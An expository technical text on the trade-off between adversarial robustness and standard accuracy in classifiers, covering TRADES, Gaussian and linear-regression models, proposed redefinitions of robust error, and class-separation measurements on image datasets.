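TRADES needs a version of the error decomposition that a training algorithm can minimise. Training algorithms use a surrogate loss, a function that falls gradually as the network's answers improve. The number of errors is unsuitable because a small change to the network's weights usually changes none of its predicted labels, so the number stays the same.

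For two classes, let $f(x)$ be a score whose sign is the predicted label. The product $y f(x)$ is positive when the prediction is right. The surrogate loss $\phi(y f(x))$ is large when this product is negative, as with the hinge loss. Zhang and colleagues require the loss to be "classification-calibrated", meaning that wherever one label is more probable than the other, a score with the wrong sign has a higher expected loss than the best score.

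Theorem 3.1 then gives an upper bound for every classifier, every distribution and every $\lambda > 0$:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\text{std}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Here $R^*_{\text{std}}$ is the standard error of the Bayes classifier, $R_\phi(f)$ is the average surrogate loss and $R^*_\phi$ is the lowest possible average. The function $\psi^{-1}$ converts excess surrogate loss into excess error. It depends on $\phi$, and for the hinge loss it leaves its input unchanged.

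The proof bounds each part of the decomposition separately. By an earlier theorem of Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, the excess standard error is at most the first term on the right. For the boundary error, Zhang and colleagues drop the condition that the classifier labels the input correctly, which can only increase the probability. This leaves the probability that the predicted label changes somewhere within $\varepsilon$ of the input. If it does, $f(x)f(x')$ is negative or zero for some $x'$, and the surrogate loss there is at least 1, so the average worst-case loss is at least this probability.

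Zhang and colleagues checked the bound on MNIST by training a network to tell ones from threes, with an attack radius of 0.1 and the hinge loss. For four values of $\lambda$, the two sides of the bound differed by 0.0059 to 0.0068. Zhang and colleagues describe these differences as very small, but the left side was only 0.0057 to 0.0066, because the network was more than 99.3% accurate under attack. The right side was therefore about twice the left.

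By Theorem 3.2, the bound cannot be improved in general. For any $\theta$ between 0 and 1, there exist a distribution, a classifier and a $\lambda$ such that the left side equals $\theta$ and the bound is tight up to an arbitrarily small error. The theorem assumes a surrogate loss that approaches zero for confident, correct answers.

This proves only that a bad classifier exists, not that some robust error is unavoidable. Their construction has two possible inputs. With the hinge loss and $\theta = 0.4$, each input can have the label +1 with probability 70%. The classifier in the proof answers −1 everywhere and is wrong 70% of the time, while the Bayes classifier answers +1 everywhere and is wrong 30% of the time. The difference is 0.4, as required. Neither classifier has a decision boundary, so both have zero boundary error. The Bayes classifier therefore has the lowest possible standard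 error and the lowest possible robust error, so the bound is tight even though accuracy and robustness do not conflict on this task.

In Theorem 3.2, Zhang et al. choose both the distribution and the classifier to make the bound tight, whereas the striped example and the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues apply to every classifier on a fixed distribution.

The upper bound is also a limited guarantee about training. It compares a classifier's robust error with the lowest *standard* error, and on the published stripes these differ by at least 50 percentage points for every classifier, so a large value doesn't show whether a more robust classifier exists. A more useful guarantee would bound the gap between a classifier's robust error and the lowest robust error in its hypothesis class, based on how far its training loss is from the minimum. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves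 that no useful guarantee of this kind exists for convex losses evaluated at the worst perturbation, under mild assumptions that most hypothesis classes used in practice satisfy. These losses include the usual ones for adversarial training.

### How TRADES trains a network

The bound suggests minimising its two terms together:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(y f(x)\big) + \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

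The first term rewards correct answers on unchanged inputs, and the second penalizes scores that change sign under attack. Zhang and colleagues leave out $\psi^{-1}$ for simplicity and use $\lambda$ to balance the terms.

When $\lambda$ is very large, the argument of the penalty is close to zero whatever the classifier outputs, so only accuracy matters. When $\lambda$ is very small, any change of sign incurs a very large penalty. On the published stripes, the solution therefore approaches the Bayes classifier as $\lambda$ grows and the constant classifier as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero.

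Image benchmarks have more than two classes, so Zhang and colleagues replace the surrogate with cross-entropy and move $\lambda$ outside the penalty. They call this extension a heuristic, since the two theorems cover only the two-class version. If $p(x)$ denotes the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, the usual form of the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p_y(x) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

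The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. In the original paper, the penalty is a cross-entropy between the two predictions, which differs from the divergence by an amount that does not depend on $\delta$, so the worst perturbation is the same.

Suppose a network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9 on the unchanged image and 0.6 on the perturbed one. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With $1/\lambda = 6$, the penalty is 1.36, about 13 times the first term. The network classifies both images correctly, but the penalty still applies because it depends on the change in confidence.

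For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each image. Without the noise, the two predictions would be identical and the divergence would have a gradient of zero, which gives the attack no direction.
2. It takes ten PGD steps of size 0.007, within a radius of 0.031, in the direction that increases the divergence.
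3. It updates the weights to lower the loss on the unchanged images plus $1/\lambda$ times the penalty on the perturbed ones.

Researchers still use TRADES as a point of comparison. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, tests it with ten attack steps and $1/\lambda = 6$.

Unlike the loss in Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, the penalty in TRADES never uses the correct label. It can therefore be applied to unlabelled images, but when the network misclassifies an image, the penalty encourages it to give the same wrong answer for perturbed versions of that image. This happens because a step in the proof of Theorem 3.1 drops the condition that the network's answer is correct. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes this effect as a problem and mentions MART, a later variant that treats misclassified images separately.

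Searching for the worst perturbation is essential for robustness. Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with an older method that penalises changes in the network's output under random noise. Its standard accuracy was 94.64%, but its robust accuracy was 0.15%. On the same wide residual architecture, TRADES with $1/\lambda = 1$ reached 88.64% standard accuracy and 49.14% robust accuracy, better on both measures than the network of Mądry and colleagues. An entry based on TRADES also won a competition with about 2,000 submissions at NeurIPS 2018, a machine-learning conference.

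### Changing the weight

Zhang and colleagues then trained networks with ten values of $1/\lambda$ to see how the weight on the penalty affects accuracy. They used ResNet-18, a smaller residual network, for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, and a small convolutional network for MNIST with a radius of 0.1. They measured robust accuracy with PGD, using 20 steps for CIFAR-10 and 40 for MNIST.

| $1/\lambda$ | CIFAR-10 standard accuracy | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | MNIST standard accuracy | MNIST robust accuracy |
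|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 99.35% | 93.21% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 99.29% | 95.45% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 99.24% | 95.57% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, each increase in the weight raised robust accuracy and lowered standard accuracy, with steadily less robust accuracy gained for each point of standard accuracy lost. Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered standard accuracy by 4, while increasing it from 3 to 5 raised robust accuracy by only 1 point and lowered standard accuracy by 2. On MNIST, robust accuracy rose by 4.6 points over the whole range and standard accuracy fell by only 0.25 points. Zhang et al. suggest this is probably because the task is easier.

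Zhang and colleagues write that the pattern "verifies our theory on the trade-off between robustness and accuracy". This is too strong, because the identity and the theorems also hold when there is no trade-off. The sweep shows that a trade-off exists for this network, trained in this way on this dataset, and how much standard accuracy a user has to give up for a given gain in robustness. It can't show that another classifier would have the same trade-off.

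Zhang et al. also report a model that did better on both measures. With $1/\lambda = 6$, their wide residual network had 84.92% standard accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under the same 20-step attack, which were 3 and 6 points higher than for the ResNet-18 trained with a weight of 5. Changing the loss function can also improve both. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) reports that a later method had higher standard and robust accuracy than TRADES in every setting of its experiments.

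How much standard accuracy TRADES loses at a higher weight depends on the details of training. When Yang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with weights of 1, 3 and 6, standard accuracy was 84.96%, 85.55% and 84.46%, while robust accuracy rose from 43.66% to 46.63% and then 48.58%. Standard accuracy barely changed, whereas in the original sweep it fell by more than 5 points between weights of 1 and 5. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised both accuracies at weights of 3 and 6.

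Their MNIST results fit a fixed trade-off less well. When Zhang et al. raised the weight from 1 to 6 in the smaller of two networks, standard accuracy fell from 99.26% to 97.54% and robust accuracy fell from 96.60% to 93.68%. In the larger network, standard accuracy stayed at about 99.6% and robust accuracy rose from 98.10% to 98.73%. If the weight only moved a network along a limit set by the data, the smaller network could not have become worse on both measures.

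The choice of attack adds some uncertainty, mainly at low weights. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that TRADES sometimes produces networks that resist PGD without being robust. They trained two networks with the same settings but different random seeds on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 with 100 classes:

| CIFAR-100 network, $1/\lambda = 3$ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD with 10 steps | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
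|---|---|---|---|
| Regular run | 53.63% | 24.41% | 20.27% |
| Unstable run | 55.93% | 28.72% | 10.42% |

The second network's loss had become so uneven around each image that gradients no longer led PGD to the damaging perturbations. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced the network's accuracy to 12.15%. Anyone who used only PGD would therefore wrongly conclude that the second network was both more accurate and more robust.

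Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. At a learning rate of 0.1, all 30 of their runs with a weight of 1 were unstable, compared with 1 of 30 with a weight of 6. Instability was less likely on CIFAR-10, so it may not have affected the original sweep much. If it did, the true robust accuracies at low weights are lower than the table shows, and raising the weight improves robustness more than the table suggests.

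Hongyang Zhang, the first author of the TRADES paper, also co-wrote the 2020 paper by Yang and colleagues, which argues that image benchmarks have no inherent trade-off. The two papers are compatible because the striped example proves that a trade-off is inherent when classes touch and the bands are narrow compared with the attack radius, but is not evidence that photographs are arranged this way.

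## Later proofs for overlapping classes, and the objection that the attack changes the true class

Later researchers proved that some standard statistical models also have a trade-off. In these models, the classes follow overlapping bell curves, so even the Bayes classifier makes mistakes. Critics mainly object that, because the classes overlap, an attacker can move an input to a place where the other label is more likely, and a classifier that changes its answer there is arguably right.

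### Two bell curves on a line

Suppose each input is a single number. Inputs labeled +1 follow a normal distribution with mean 1, inputs labeled −1 follow one with mean −1, and both have variance 1. A classifier outputs +1 for inputs above a threshold $c$ and −1 for inputs below it. An attacker can move each input by up to $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

The attacker causes an error on every positive input below $c + 0.5$ and every negative input above $c - 0.5$. These are the same errors the classifier would make without an attack if both classes were shifted half a unit towards each other. The most robust threshold is therefore the best ordinary threshold for classes with means of 0.5 and −0.5.

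If the two classes are equally common, that threshold is 0 with or without the attack, by symmetry. Its standard error is 15.9% and its robust error is 30.9%, both the lowest any classifier can achieve. The attack nearly doubles the error, but making the classifier robust does not reduce its standard accuracy.

Now suppose 80% of inputs are negative. If $\pi$ is the share of positive inputs, the most robust threshold is

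$$c = \frac{\ln\big((1-\pi)/\pi\big)}{2(1-\varepsilon)}$$

With $\pi = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.69 without an attack and 1.39 at an attack radius of 0.5. Moving the threshold from 0.69 to 1.39 raises the standard error from 11.2% to 13.7%.

| Attack radius | Most robust threshold | Its standard error | Its robust error | Robust error of the Bayes classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
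| 0.25 | 0.92 | 11.6% | 15.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% | 20.8% |
| 0.75 | 2.77 | 19.2% | 20.0% | 27.2% |

The threshold moves because the attack changes which points a small shift to the right from 0.69 affects. Without an attack, the shift corrects negatives and misclassifies positives at the threshold, where the classes are equally dense, so the gains and losses cancel out. Under attack, it corrects negatives at 0.19 and misclassifies positives at 1.19. There are twice as many of these negatives as positives, so the shift improves accuracy under attack. With equal class sizes, the two groups are mirror images and cancel out at any attack radius.

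The accuracy loss falls on the rare positive class. The Bayes classifier gets 62% of unchanged positive inputs right, but the most robust classifier at radius 0.5 gets only 35% right. At radius 0.75, the most robust classifier predicts −1 almost everywhere.

The loss of accuracy also depends on how much the classes overlap. When the class means are 5 and −5, an attack radius of 0.5 moves the threshold only from 0.139 to 0.154, and the standard error stays below one in a million.

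### More dimensions and other attacks

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) proved in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that the same calculation works in any number of dimensions. They assume two normally distributed classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same variance in every direction, and an ℓ2 attack with a radius $\varepsilon$ smaller than the length of $\mu$. The most robust classifier is then the Bayes classifier for the same task with both means moved toward the origin by $\varepsilon$. This classifier differs from the original Bayes classifier only if one class is more common than the other.

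Their proof covers every classifier, not just thresholds. It relies on the fact that, under a normal distribution, among all regions with a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when expanded to include all points within $\varepsilon$ of it.

Given any classifier, one can replace the region where it outputs −1 with a half-space that contains the same share of positive inputs. Attacks on positive inputs then succeed no more often than before. One can do the same for the region where it outputs +1. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on choosing between two hypotheses, guarantees that the two half-spaces leave no gap between them. If they overlap, one can trim them without increasing either error. The result is a linear classifier that is at least as good as the original on both standard and robust error. A deep network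 with unlimited data therefore can't avoid the trade-off in the table.

Dobriban and colleagues also give an example of three classes on a line, with shares of 35%, 30% and 35%. The Bayes classifier predicts the middle class near zero, but a classifier that never predicts it has a lower robust error. In such cases, a small change in the task can abruptly change the most robust classifier.

With equal class sizes, whether there is a trade-off depends on the shape of the attack. For ℓ∞ attacks, Dobriban and colleagues found that the most robust linear classifier reduces the size of each feature's mean by $\varepsilon$ and ignores any feature whose mean is no larger than $\varepsilon$ in size. Suppose two features have means of 1 and 0.25 in one class and −1 and −0.25 in the other, each with variance 1, and the attack radius $\varepsilon$ is 0.25. The most robust linear classifier ignores the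 second feature and has an error of 15.9% on unperturbed inputs, compared with 15.1% for the Bayes classifier. Robust classifiers must also give up weak features in the example of Tsipras et al.

### Features with unequal variances

Unequal variances also produce a trade-off, even for ℓ2 attacks and equally common classes. If the features are independent, the Bayes classifier weights each by its mean divided by its variance. The most robust classifier instead divides the mean by the variance plus a constant $\tau$, which grows with the attack radius. Adding $\tau$ has the largest effect on features with small variances, which the Bayes classifier weights heavily.

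For example, suppose that in one class, one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25. In the other class, the means have the opposite sign. The Bayes classifier gives the second feature eight times the weight of the first. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the most robust classifier gives it only 1.6 times the weight.

| Classifier | Standard error | Robust error, ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
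|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 1.3% | 33.2% |
| Most robust | 4.7% | 21.3% |

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) applies this to transformers, the architecture behind large language models. The theorem covers transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention. They receive labelled examples of a new task and the input to classify, and adapt to the task without changing their weights.

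Kumano proved that adversarial training gives such a transformer a standard error higher than the Bayes classifier's by a fixed amount, even with infinitely many training tasks and infinitely many examples of each. This gap requires an attack radius above zero and class means that differ along directions with at least two different variances. If all those variances are equal, the transformer loses no standard accuracy.

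The theorem also assumes that the classes are equally common and normally distributed, that all tasks are rotations of a single task, and that the ℓ2 radius is smaller than the distance from the origin to each class mean. It further assumes that the transformer has at least as many layers as there are different variances among the relevant directions, and that training finds the minimum of a smooth, convex loss such as the logistic loss.

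Under these conditions, the trained transformer matches the most robust classifier for each task. Its loss of accuracy therefore comes from the data distribution and the attack, not from a weakness of transformers or of adversarial training. In Kumano's experiments on photographs, which used ordinary attention, adversarial training also raised robust accuracy and lowered standard accuracy, but these experiments cannot show that the cause is the same.

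### Linear regression

A similar conflict arises when the task is to predict a number. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) assumes independent normal features with variance 1. The correct output $y$ is a weighted sum of the features, with weights $\theta_0$, plus normally distributed noise. The predictor is also a weighted sum, with weights $\theta$, and its loss is the squared error.

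An ℓ2 attacker can push the prediction away from $y$ by $\varepsilon$ times the length of $\theta$, so the worst-case loss is

$$\big(|y - x^\top\theta| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|\big)^2$$

Shorter weight vectors give the attacker less influence. Javanmard and colleagues proved that the best compromises between ordinary and worst-case loss all have weights $\theta_0/(1+\gamma)$ for some $\gamma \ge 0$. These are the true weights $\theta_0$, all scaled down by the same factor.

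With one feature, a true weight of 1, a noise variance of 1 and a radius of 0.5, the most robust weight is about 0.52. Using it instead of 1 lowers the average worst-case loss from 2.05 to 1.76 but raises the average ordinary loss from 1 to 1.23.

Javanmard and colleagues compare only linear predictors in their proof, so their result is narrower in this respect than the one for two Gaussian classes. They nevertheless describe it as a limit for any algorithm, with any amount of data and computing power.

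### When the old answer is no longer the best one

In the example with 80% negative inputs, suppose an attacker moves an input from 0.5 to 1. The label −1 is more likely at 0.5, but +1 has a probability of 65% at 1, so the Bayes classifier changes its prediction to +1. The robust error counts this as a mistake if the original label was −1. The most robust classifier predicts −1 up to 1.39, where the probability of +1 is 80%.

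When the Bayes classifier is used on overlapping Gaussian classes, every successful attack on a correctly classified input moves it to a point where the other label is more likely, because the classifier changes its answer only at such points. The same happens in the striped example in Zhang et al., where the other label is certain in the new band.

The problem is even clearer in linear regression. If an attacker adds $\delta$ to an input, the true weighted sum changes by $\delta^\top\theta_0$. The prediction of a model with the correct weights changes by the same amount, but the worst-case loss still compares it with the old output. If the loss used the new output instead, the only error under the correct weights would be the noise, and shrinking the weights would not reduce the loss.

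A classifier is excessively invariant if it keeps its answer when the true class has changed, and a constant classifier is the extreme case. Dobriban and colleagues mention related work by Tramèr and colleagues on a trade-off between this failure and ordinary adversarial vulnerability. Tramèr and colleagues made small changes to images that altered the class people saw, but networks trained to be robust kept their old answers. Standard robustness tests would count those answers as correct, so robust training can cause errors that the robust error does not measure.

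### Letting the radius follow the data

One response is to require robustness only as far as the data allow. In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) first ask when requiring robustness within a fixed radius is harmless. They define the margin rate as the probability that an input lies within a given distance of the Bayes classifier's decision boundary. Where inputs never occur, they give the Bayes classifier the label of the nearest labeled region.

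Suppose the margin rate at the attack radius is 1%. The Bayes classifier's robust error is then at most 1 percentage point above its standard error. No classifier's robust error is below the Bayes classifier's standard error, so the Bayes classifier's robust error is within 1 point of the lowest possible. By similar reasoning, the most robust classifier's standard error is within 1 point of the lowest possible.

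This bound is safe but can be loose. In the example with 80% negative inputs, 15.5% of inputs lie within 0.5 of the Bayes threshold, while robustness lowers standard accuracy by only 2.5 points. Chowdhury and Urner also show that the bound can fail abruptly. For some distributions with completely separate classes, a radius just above the safe limit makes the most accurate and the most robust classifiers disagree on half of all inputs.

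They therefore propose a radius that varies with the input and equals the distance over which the Bayes classifier's label stays the same. A classifier must label the input correctly and give the same label everywhere within that radius. The Bayes classifier always meets the second condition, so its adaptive error equals its standard error. Both errors are as low as possible, so under this definition there is no trade-off for any distribution.

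Chowdhury and Urner acknowledge that one can't estimate this error directly from data, because it depends on the unknown Bayes classifier. As a substitute, they measure the distance from each training example to the nearest one with a different label. They then require the classifier to give a constant answer within a fixed fraction of that distance around the example. If the fraction is at most one half, the requirements for different classes never conflict.

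They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on points sampled from these regions still approaches perfect standard accuracy when each input has only one possible label. However, the number of examples the proof requires grows at least exponentially with the number of features, so the guarantee is useless for a photograph with thousands of pixel values. Their experiments use only synthetic data.

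### Comparing each answer with the truth at the same point

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, keep a fixed radius but change what counts as the right answer. Let $q(x)$ be the true label probabilities at $x$ and $p(x)$ the network's. Adversarial training with the usual loss amounts to minimising the first expression below, and their alternative, SCORE (self-consistent robust error), is the second:

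$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big], \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(x')\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first compares the network's prediction at the attacked point with the truth at the original point, while the second compares that prediction with the truth at the attacked point. A network that outputs the true probabilities everywhere has a SCORE of zero, so it is optimal by this measure as well as on unchanged inputs.

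For predicted labels instead of probabilities, the corresponding error is the probability that an attacker can reach any point where the classifier disagrees with the most probable label. Applying it to the two worked examples reverses the ranking of the classifiers:

| Task | Classifier | Usual robust error | Redefined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian classes, 80% negative, radius 0.5 | Bayes, threshold 0.69 | 20.8% | 0% |
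| Gaussian classes, 80% negative, radius 0.5 | Threshold 1.39 | 18.6% | 21.2% |
| Stripes as wide as the radius | Bayes | 100% | 0% |
| Stripes as wide as the radius | Constant | 50% | 100% |

(The redefined error of the Bayes classifier is 0% even for the Gaussian classes, where it mislabels 11.2% of unchanged inputs, because the comparison is with the most probable label and not with the label that actually occurred.)

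For images, however, Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable label never changes within the attack radius. Under that assumption, the same classifiers have the lowest robust error under the usual definition and the new one, and the Bayes classifier is among them. The redefinition matters for label errors only in cases that they assume do not occur, and they still test their networks with AutoAttack.

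Their argument about images therefore concerns the training loss. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 for one image and 0.7 for another within the radius. Both images have the same most probable label, but the usual robust loss pushes the network towards equal predictions for them. Pang and colleagues argue that this makes networks too smooth. In a one-dimensional test with 60,000 examples, a small network trained with the usual robust loss did not converge to the true probabilities, while one trained with SCORE came close.

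Nobody knows how the true class probabilities vary between images, so one can't minimise SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues instead replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. SCORE is then at most the usual robust loss plus a constant that measures how much the true probabilities vary within the radius. Once the usual loss falls below that constant, reducing it further can increase SCORE. They suggest this may explain overfitting in adversarial training.

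They used squared error because, in practice, networks trained poorly with plain distances. The table shows averages over five runs of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The squared-error versions also cap the loss on each example.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, usual loss | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| Adversarial training, squared error | 82.80% | 49.63% |
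| TRADES, usual loss | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, squared error | 83.75% | 49.57% |

The improvement in standard accuracy under TRADES is useful, but it is weak evidence that a faulty definition caused the original drop in accuracy. The new training loss still compares predictions at attacked points with those at the original points, and squared error may help for reasons unrelated to the definition.

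### The case for a fixed radius

A tester can measure the usual robust error with only labelled test images, a classifier and an attack, without knowing the correct label of any perturbed image. Public benchmarks such as RobustBench use it for this reason. Both alternatives depend on the Bayes classifier or the true label probabilities, which researchers don't know for photographs.

In some applications the old label also remains correct by definition. A spammer who rewords a message to resemble ordinary mail has still sent spam, so a filter that labels it harmless makes a mistake, even if most messages with that wording are harmless. The Gaussian models describe this situation well, and the trade-off in them is real for such applications.

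For photographs, the usual definition is reasonable if the radius is too small to change what the picture shows. The redefinitions are most persuasive at larger radii or for pictures that are already ambiguous. But they make the Bayes classifier optimal for any data distribution, so they rule out a trade-off by definition. They therefore can't show whether photographs have a trade-off under the usual definition.

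### The accuracy loss that remains

The redefinitions don't account for most of the accuracy that CIFAR-10 networks lose. The standard perturbations rarely change what a person sees, and Yang and colleagues found that the classes in real image datasets are separated. If the true class stays the same within the radius, a perfect classifier would be equally accurate on unchanged and attacked images. Pang and colleagues also used a million generated images to train their most accurate networks against these perturbations. Those networks averaged 89.28% standard accuracy and 60.13% robust accuracy. Their standard accuracy was still about 6 points below that of the ordinary network in Zhang et al.

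Unequal class sizes can't explain this either, because CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class. Unequal variances are a more plausible link between the Gaussian models and photographs, but in those models the accuracy lost to robustness also depends on how much the classes overlap. Ordinary networks label about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so its classes probably overlap less than those in the worked examples.

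Ambiguous images may explain part of the loss of accuracy. Dong and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network classified them correctly under attack during training. The lowest-ranked images looked ambiguous or did not fit their labels well, and after small perturbations even people could not easily identify them. It is doubtful that the original labels are still correct for these perturbed images.

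Pang and colleagues themselves write that an "empirical trade-off still exists" under their definition, and they attribute it to insufficient training data.

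## Whether classes in real image data are far enough apart

A trade-off can be inherent only if an attacker can make inputs from different classes look the same to a classifier. Yang and colleagues measured the distances between classes in four image datasets and found that the classes are too far apart for attacks within the usual radii to do this. They conclude that classifiers with excellent standard and robust accuracy should exist for such data, and that current training methods cause the trade-off seen in practice. The theorem behind this conclusion is correct, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets, so they are weaker evidence for the theorem's main assumption than they seem.

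### The theorem

A distribution is r-separated if inputs from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. By Theorem 4.2 of Yang et al., every r-separated distribution has a classifier with 100% standard accuracy and 100% robust accuracy against attacks of radius $r$.

The proof constructs this classifier. Let $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ be the set of all possible inputs of class $i$, and let

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\text{dist}\big(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big)$$

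be the distance from $x$ to the nearest member of that class, in units of $r$. The classifier chooses the class with the smallest $f_i(x)$.

Take an input $x$ of class $y$. It belongs to its own class, so $f_y(x) = 0$, and every other $f_j(x)$ is at least 2. By the triangle inequality, moving $x$ by at most $r$ changes each of these values by at most 1. After the attack, $f_y$ is therefore at most 1 and every other $f_j$ is at least 1, so the correct class is still the nearest. (If two classes are exactly $2r$ apart, an attacker who uses the whole radius can produce a tie, but any smaller attack fails.)

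The function $f$ changes by at most $1/r$ per unit of distance, so it has a local Lipschitz constant of $1/r$. A small local Lipschitz constant alone doesn't make a classifier robust, since a constant function has the smallest possible one. The scores of the correct and incorrect classes must also be far enough apart.

The theorem holds for any norm and any number of classes, but the classifier needs the complete sets $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$. For the cat class in CIFAR-10, that means every cat photograph that could occur, not just the 5,000 in the training set.

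### The measured distances

For each training and test image, Yang and colleagues found the nearest training image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ distance on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the smallest distances. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Dataset | Attack radius $\varepsilon$ | Distance needed, $2\varepsilon$ | Smallest train–train distance | Smallest test–train distance |
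|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances are larger than $2\varepsilon$, by a factor of 1.5 for SVHN and 18 for Restricted ImageNet. The MNIST distance would still be larger than $2\varepsilon$ at the radius of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used.

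Yang and colleagues removed a few images before calculating the training distances for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. One SVHN image appeared twice, labelled once as a one and once as a five, and another pair was very close because one image was noisy and mislabelled. Restricted ImageNet contained three pictures that each appeared twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two other noisy images. Strictly, neither full dataset is r-separated, because each contains identical images with different labels, and the distance between those is zero. But the exceptions hardly affect the achievable accuracy, since they are so rare. In SVHN, they made up only 3 of 73,257 images.

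### Why the distances do not rule out the Tsipras et al. mechanism

Yang and colleagues give two reasons why Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras et al. should not apply to these datasets. First, the theorem's distribution is not r-separated, because its first feature is sometimes wrong and its weak features can take any value in either class. Second, the theorem requires an attack radius of at least $2\eta$, but the radii used on images are much smaller than the distances between classes.

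This second comparison is misleading because $\eta$ is how far the label shifts the average of one weak feature, not a distance between examples. The ℓ∞ distance between two examples is the largest difference in any feature, and random variation can make it large even when $\eta$ is tiny.

In a sample of 50,000 points from the earlier example (10,000 weak features, $\eta = 0.03$, attack radius 0.06), every pair with different labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart. The required distance is 0.12, over 30 times smaller, so the sample would pass the separation test much more easily than CIFAR-10 does. Some classifier would therefore be perfectly accurate and robust on that sample. On new points from the same distribution, however, any classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

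The same problem could affect images. Two photographs might be 0.22 apart because of a single pixel value, even if they differ by less than 0.06 in each of the other 3,071. The measurements therefore can't show whether photographs contain many weak features that an attacker can reverse together.

### The test with random labels

Yang and colleagues also measured the distances after assigning labels at random, to check that images from different classes are farther apart than images from the same class. The smallest training distances support this, since random labels reduced them from 0.737 to 0.231 on MNIST and from 0.212 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10. But the average distance to the nearest image with a different label hardly changed on CIFAR-10, going from 0.479 to 0.476 with random labels.

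The randomly labelled versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 still pass the separation test, because their smallest distances both exceed $2\varepsilon$. (SVHN and Restricted ImageNet fail it, with distances of 0.012 and 0.) The theorem therefore guarantees that some classifier gets every randomly labelled CIFAR-10 image right under every attack of radius 0.031. But no classifier could expect to be right more than 10% of the time on new images with random labels.

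Separation within a dataset therefore shows only that no two images with different labels are close together, not that the labels follow a pattern a robust classifier could learn from those images.

### From the datasets to new images

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution, but argue that close images from different classes must at least be rare, because they found none in the test sets. The test–train distances support a claim of this kind. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is within $2\varepsilon$ of a training image with a different label, so probably less than about 0.03% of new images would be. But this estimate covers only closeness to the 50,000 training images, which are a tiny sample of the photographs that could occur.

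A finite training set also can't replace the complete classes in the proof. A new photograph of a cat is at distance zero from the set of all possible cat photographs, but its nearest training image may be of a dog. Yang and colleagues note that their classifier matches a nearest-neighbour classifier only with infinitely many examples or when the complete classes are known.

Human perception gives a better reason to expect separation. If two photographs of different classes were less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the image halfway between them would be within $\varepsilon$ of both. When $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, people would usually see the same object in all three images, so the two original labels could not both be clearly right. This argument assumes that human judgement defines the true class, and it does not apply to images that are already ambiguous.

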